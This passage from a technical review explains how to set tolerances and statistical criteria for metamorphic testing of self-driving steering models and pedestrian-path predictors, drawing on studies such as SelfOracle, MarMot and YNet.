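Haq's group then used more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation to look for conditions in which testing on images would be enough. No rule they found predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy. In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco and colleagues conclude more generally that an error on stored images does not reveal how a small mistake leads to a failure, so they test the whole driving system.

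Better recordings can make image tests more informative. In Codevilla's experiment, squared steering error predicted completed trips much better when the recordings included views from off the expert's path:

| Study and measure of error | Correlation with driving |
|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues: squared error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| The same, on drives with deliberate steering disturbances | 0.54 |
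| The same, with two side cameras added | 0.77 |
| Aich and colleagues: errors weighted by the model's uncertainty | 0.69 |
| The same, with uncertainty taken from several networks | 0.80 |

Side cameras and disturbed drives show the road as the car would see it after a mistake, so they test whether the model steers back. A metamorphic tester could add fog to the side-camera images. This would make it easier to detect a model that keeps the correct steering angle in the middle of the lane but fails to recover from the edge of the lane.

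Aich's group gave more weight to errors on images where the model was uncertain. To measure uncertainty, they randomly switched off parts of the network several times and recorded how much its output varied. Their measure had a correlation of 0.69 with their driving score, a modest improvement on about 0.61 for the best older measure. They also optimised how their measure combines different kinds of error, which may have inflated its result. On long outdoor routes with a radio-controlled car, the plain average error in steering and speed control predicted the driving score better than their measure did.

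These correlations help rank models, but none of them identifies an angle below which a car is safe. With a simulator, the tester can let the model drive the same route in clear weather and in fog, and apply the 0.9-metre tolerance to the car's position without converting it into degrees. The result still depends on how well the simulator reproduces the fog and the car's steering.

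## Tolerances taken from statistical tests

A simulated car may follow slightly different paths on two identical runs. Suppose its largest distance from the lane centre is normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 metres. This distance will then differ by more than 0.2 metres between two drives in the same clear weather about a third of the time. A tester who compares one clear drive with one foggy drive therefore cannot tell whether a difference of that size came from the fog.

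### Why identical runs differ

Timing is one cause, because the simulator and the steering model often run as separate programs and the model steers on whichever frame has just arrived. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, recorded Udacity's simulator at 10 to 13 frames a second. At their top speed of 30 mph, the car travels 1.0 to 1.3 metres between frames. Steering slightly earlier or later changes what the camera sees next, so a small difference can grow during a drive. The size of the effect depends on the simulator and the computer, and a tester can measure it by repeating the original drive before adding any fog.

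Training is another cause of variation. *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* (Rehman and Izurieta, 2025) explains that a network starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same data give slightly different answers. Fixing the random seed does not always prevent this, because parallel calculations on graphics processors can still vary. The effect can be large. In *MarMot*, one monitoring network was trained ten times, and the number of false alarms on the same normal driving ranged from zero to four.

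Some models, such as those that predict several possible paths for a pedestrian, also sample their outputs at random. A trained steering network like Epoch returns practically the same angle each time it processes a stored image, so one pair of outputs is enough to judge that image. The tester needs statistics only to draw conclusions about other images or whole drives.

### Running both cases many times

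Guderlei and Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing in 2007 for programs with random output. Yoo, in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, sets out the procedure. The tester runs the program N times on the original input and N times on the changed one, then uses a statistical test to decide whether the two sets of outputs have the same mean. For a mirror test, the tester would first reverse the sign of the original outputs. In general, the hypothesis is

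$$\text{mean of } f(T_{\text{in}}(x)) = \text{mean of } T_{\text{out}}(f(x)).$$

Yoo tried this on a program that uses a randomised search to choose which features to include in the next version of a piece of software. Listing the features in a different order should not affect the quality of the result. Yoo put 86 real faults into the program and ran each faulty version 30 times on each ordering. Depending on the problem, the method caught between 24 and 50 of the faults. A time limit caught 22 of these because they made the program run forever, and the statistical comparison found between 2 and 28 of the other 64.

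Ten other changes to the code did not affect what the program did. Across nine problems, the test flagged these harmless versions in 11 of 90 cases, while a test at the 5% level should have flagged four or five. Perhaps the order of the features slightly affects this kind of search, in which case the relation would not hold exactly.

Comparing means also misses any fault that doesn't change the mean, such as steering that swings equally far to both sides. In *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests*, Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues (2007) measured this effect on a mathematical function fed with random numbers. With samples of 1,000, comparing the mean with its known value caught 111 faulty versions, and checking the variance as well raised this to 194.

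Rehman and Izurieta apply the idea to networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They train several copies of a network and compare the copies' results on original and changed data, which exposed 85.71% of the faults they had planted in the code. This suits a search for bugs in a training program. But a car runs one particular network, which may steer badly in fog even if other networks trained by the same program behave well on average.

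### A harmless shift and a dangerous one

A significance test asks whether chance alone could plausibly explain a difference. For n pairs of frames with an average shift of $\bar{d}$ and a standard deviation of s, the usual statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{n}}.$$

At the 5% level, the tester reports a violation if t is larger than about 2, or somewhat more for small samples. Because t grows with n, any nonzero shift becomes significant with enough frames.

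Suppose for now that s is 1 degree at the tyres and the frames are independent. A shift of 0.1 degrees, which is harmless if the model corrects it within a second or two, becomes significant at about 400 frames, or 20 seconds of the Udacity recordings. On a drive of 5,614 frames, like the shorter of the two in the DeepRoad tests, t is 7.5. A shift of a full degree would take a car at 20 m/s out of its lane in less than a second, but with five frames t is only 2.2, below the 2.8 needed for significance at that sample size, so the test would miss this dangerous shift even though it flags the harmless one on longer recordings.

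Guderlei and colleagues deal with half of this problem by calculating how small a difference their test can reliably detect:

$$\delta = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\left(t_{1-\alpha/2} + t_{1-\beta}\right).$$

Here α is the chance of flagging a correct program, β is the chance of missing a difference of δ, and the two t values come from standard tables. In their experiment, δ fell from 0.199 with samples of 50 to 0.036 with samples of 1,500. In the steering example, with α and β both at 5%, δ is 0.85 degrees for 20 frames and 0.05 degrees for 5,614.

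So δ acts as a tolerance, but it depends on how many runs the tester has time for. To get a stable verdict, Guderlei's group repeats each test 501 times and takes a majority vote, which requires about 250,000 runs of the program. If each run were a one-minute drive in a simulator, that would take almost six months on one machine.

### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary test assumes that the relation holds until the data contradict it, so a model is more likely to pass when there is little data. Guderlei and colleagues mention earlier tests of image-processing software that swapped the two hypotheses, so that a program counted as faulty until the data showed otherwise. Equivalence testing makes the same swap with an explicit margin Δ. The tester starts from the hypothesis that the average shift is at least Δ in either direction, and passes the model only if the data rule that out. In practice,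 the tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the average shift and checks that all of it lies between −Δ and Δ.

Suppose the lane geometry gives a margin of 0.3 degrees, after allowing for the model's error on the original images. With s still at 1 degree, the two methods compare as follows:

| Average shift | Frames | Significant at 5%? | 90% interval | Verdict with a margin of 0.3° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
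| 0.1° | 20 | No | −0.29° to 0.49° | Undecided |
| 0.1° | 100 | No | −0.07° to 0.27° | Pass |
| 0.1° | 5,614 | Yes | 0.08° to 0.12° | Pass |
| 1.0° | 5 | No | 0.05° to 1.95° | Undecided |
| 1.0° | 20 | Yes | 0.61° to 1.39° | Violation |

More data now helps a good model to pass, and a small sample leads to "undecided" instead of a pass.

The 0.3-degree margin has to come from outside the statistical test. With a margin of 0.05 degrees, the same 5,614 frames would show a violation, because the whole interval lies above 0.05 degrees. The tester also cannot base the margin on the spread of the data, because a model that steers more erratically would then get a wider margin.

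The method also works for repeated drives. Suppose the car's largest distance from the lane centre averages 0.30 metres over ten clear drives and 0.42 metres over ten foggy ones, with the standard deviation of 0.15 metres assumed earlier. The 90% interval for the increase runs from almost zero to 0.24 metres, which is within a margin of 0.3 metres, so the model passes. Averages can hide rare failures, though. If the car stays on the road in all ten foggy drives, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 drives without a failure.

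### Successive frames repeat each other

All these calculations assume independent measurements, and video frames a twentieth of a second apart show nearly the same scene. If each frame's difference has a correlation ρ with the one before, and the correlation fades steadily with time, n frames carry about as much information about the average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ at 0.95, the 5,614 frames are worth 144. The value of t for the 0.1-degree shift drops from 7.5 to 1.2, which is no longer significant, and the 90% interval widens to between −0.04 and 0.24 degrees. The model still passes the equivalence test, but much less comfortably.

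Frames from one drive also share a road, a camera and a time of day, which the formula doesn't account for. A more cautious tester would calculate one average per road or per drive and use the number of averages as n.

### Thresholds calibrated on normal driving

A tester can also choose how often normal driving should set off an alarm and work back to the threshold. SelfOracle, the tool that Stocco's group built, does this for a monitor that runs while the car is driving. It is not a metamorphic test. A network called an autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild images from normal driving, and it rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately. The tool fits a gamma distribution, a curve suited to positive and lopsided quantities, to the errors on normal images. If F(e) is the share of normal errors up to e according to this curve, and q is the acceptable share of false alarms, the threshold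 is

$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-q).$$

For the curve in their worked example, θ is about 0.056 when q is 5% and 0.065 when q is 1%. Stocco and colleagues then tested the tool on simulated drives with changing light, rain, snow and fog. They divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds and checked whether the tool raised an alarm at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. One of the two best versions scored as follows:

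| Intended false alarms | In normal driving | In unusual but harmless conditions | Failures predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 77% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 56% |

Even at 5%, a driver would get roughly one false alarm a minute. The rate more than doubles when the weather changes without causing a failure, because the threshold fits only the conditions used to set it.

The close match between 5% and 4.6% is partly luck. The curve describes single frames, and if frames were independent, a rule that flags 5% of them would flag 79% of 30-frame windows. But neighbouring frames are similar, and SelfOracle first averages the errors over several frames, so the rate per window has to be measured. Another version of SelfOracle, which predicts each frame from the previous ones, raised almost no alarms in normal driving at the 5% setting and predicted only 10% of failures, so its threshold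 was evidently too high.

*MarMot* applies metamorphic relations in a moving car. Its developers tried to set thresholds in the same way, but gave up on fitting curves because some scores matched no standard distribution. Instead, they drove a small rover around a track for seven normal laps, took the highest score for each relation and added 10%. Without that margin, an eighth, similar lap would have a one in eight chance of exceeding the highest score from the first seven, and the margin lowers that chance by an unknown amount. A percentile of the recorded scores would also have needed no curve, and would have let the developers choose how often normal driving would exceed the threshold.

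With these thresholds, the mirror relation raised no false alarms on 30 further laps of the same track and three on a second track. It also raised alarms in up to 53% of laps that the rover completed despite a disturbance or a badly trained network. Some of those alarms may have been justified, since a badly trained network can complete a lap by luck.

A poorly chosen threshold can also make a useful score ineffective. One rival monitor measured uncertainty as Aich's group did, by randomly switching off parts of the network. When distorted images caused the failures on the second track, it scored failing runs higher than normal ones about 74% of the time, but its threshold was too high to catch any of them. The developers call choosing a threshold a complex problem that needs more research.

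To calibrate a metamorphic test, the tester needs pairs of images on which the model is known to behave acceptably. Setting ε at the 95th percentile of the steering differences in the foggy pairs under test would count 5% of those pairs as violations however well the model steers. Separate calibration pairs avoid this, but the tolerance still depends on the model, as DeepTest's band does, rather than on how much room the car has in its lane.

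### Comparing sets of predicted paths

*Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* combines repeated runs with a calibrated threshold. It tests YNet, a model that predicts where a pedestrian will walk from their recent path and a map of the scene. Each prediction is a set of 20 possible paths. If the tester mirrors the map and the recent path, the predicted paths should be mirrored too. Slightly rescaling the input should not change the predicted paths once they are converted back to the original scale.

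To compare two sets, the researchers use the Wasserstein distance. They match each path in one set with a path in the other so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. They run the original case eight times and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the distances between those eight sets. They then run the changed case once and measure its distance D from each original set. A violation occurs if

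$$z = \frac{D-\mu}{\sigma}$$

is large enough to be significant at the 5% level. For example, if repeated runs differ by 10 pixels on average with a standard deviation of 2, a distance of 14 pixels gives z = 2 and counts as a violation.

The share of comparisons that violated each relation was:

| Change | Predicting 4.8 seconds ahead | Predicting 30 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror vertically | 61.0% | 33.6% |
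| Mirror horizontally | 61.9% | 33.6% |
| Change the scale | 71.1% | 44.1% |

If YNet treated the original and changed scenes alike, the rates should be around 5%, so its predictions clearly depend on orientation and scale. People may tend to keep to one side of a path, which would make the mirror relation slightly false, but that cannot explain the results for scale.

The rates do not show how far the paths moved. Short-term predictions vary less from run to run, so a smaller shift counts as a violation, which may be why their rates are higher. A model whose paths barely vary between runs would fail over a shift of a few centimetres, while one whose paths vary widely could pass after a shift of several metres. An equivalence margin in metres, based on how close a car may pass to a pedestrian, would avoid both problems.

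The researchers checked their criterion against the paths people actually took. Its violation rates were similar to those of a test based on the average error of all 20 paths (65.2% for vertical mirroring in the short term), but not to those of a test based on the best path alone (27.0%). Raising the significance threshold above 5% improved the agreement for short predictions and worsened it for long ones, so no single value suited both. Running the changed case only once is a weakness, because one unlucky set of paths can produce eight violations.

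### Many relations at once

A model that satisfies every relation will still fail some tests by chance. If a tester checks 11 independent relations at the 5% level, as many as Yousefizadeh's group used, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{11} \approx 43\%.$$

For the 75 relations that Liu's group tested, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 98% at a 5% significance level. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of relations. With 75 relations, a shift is then significant only if its p-value is below 0.0007, which requires a shift about 1.7 times as large with the same data. The correction therefore reduces false alarms but makes the tests miss more faults.

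Equivalence tests, by contrast, need no correction for multiple testing if a model must pass all 75 to be accepted. The chance of accepting a model that truly exceeds the margin on some relation is then at most 5%. But a good model may fail one of the 75 for lack of data, so the tester needs more frames or drives for each test.

False alarms from calibrated thresholds add up in a similar way. *MarMot* suggests combining the mirror, contrast and noise relations. In its simulator tests, these relations raised false alarms on 20%, 20% and 0% of normal cases, so the combination would have raised them on 20% to 40%.

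*A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms* reviewed publications from 2009 and 2010 and found that software researchers studying randomised algorithms tended not to account properly for chance.

### Using the model's own uncertainty

In their 2025 snow tests, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique add a second condition to the usual tolerance. The two outputs must be close, and the model's uncertainty u on the changed image must not exceed a threshold:

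$$u(T_{\text{in}}(x)) \le \theta_u.$$

This could catch a model that gives the right angle in snow but is close to giving another. However, the paper does not report how uncertainty was measured or the threshold value, and its results do not separate violations due to uncertainty from those due to the angle.

The condition also conflicts with the earlier requirement that confidence in distant objects should fall in fog, since a model could violate the relation by becoming less certain. If ε instead grows with the model's uncertainty, a model could pass any test by being uncertain enough.

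A tester could instead use the model's uncertainty to decide which requirement applies. If uncertainty is below θ_u, the steering has to stay within ε, and if it is above θ_u, the car has to slow down or hand control to the driver. The tester would then count how often each case occurs in fog of a known visibility, since a model that hands over control in every light mist is safe but not very useful.
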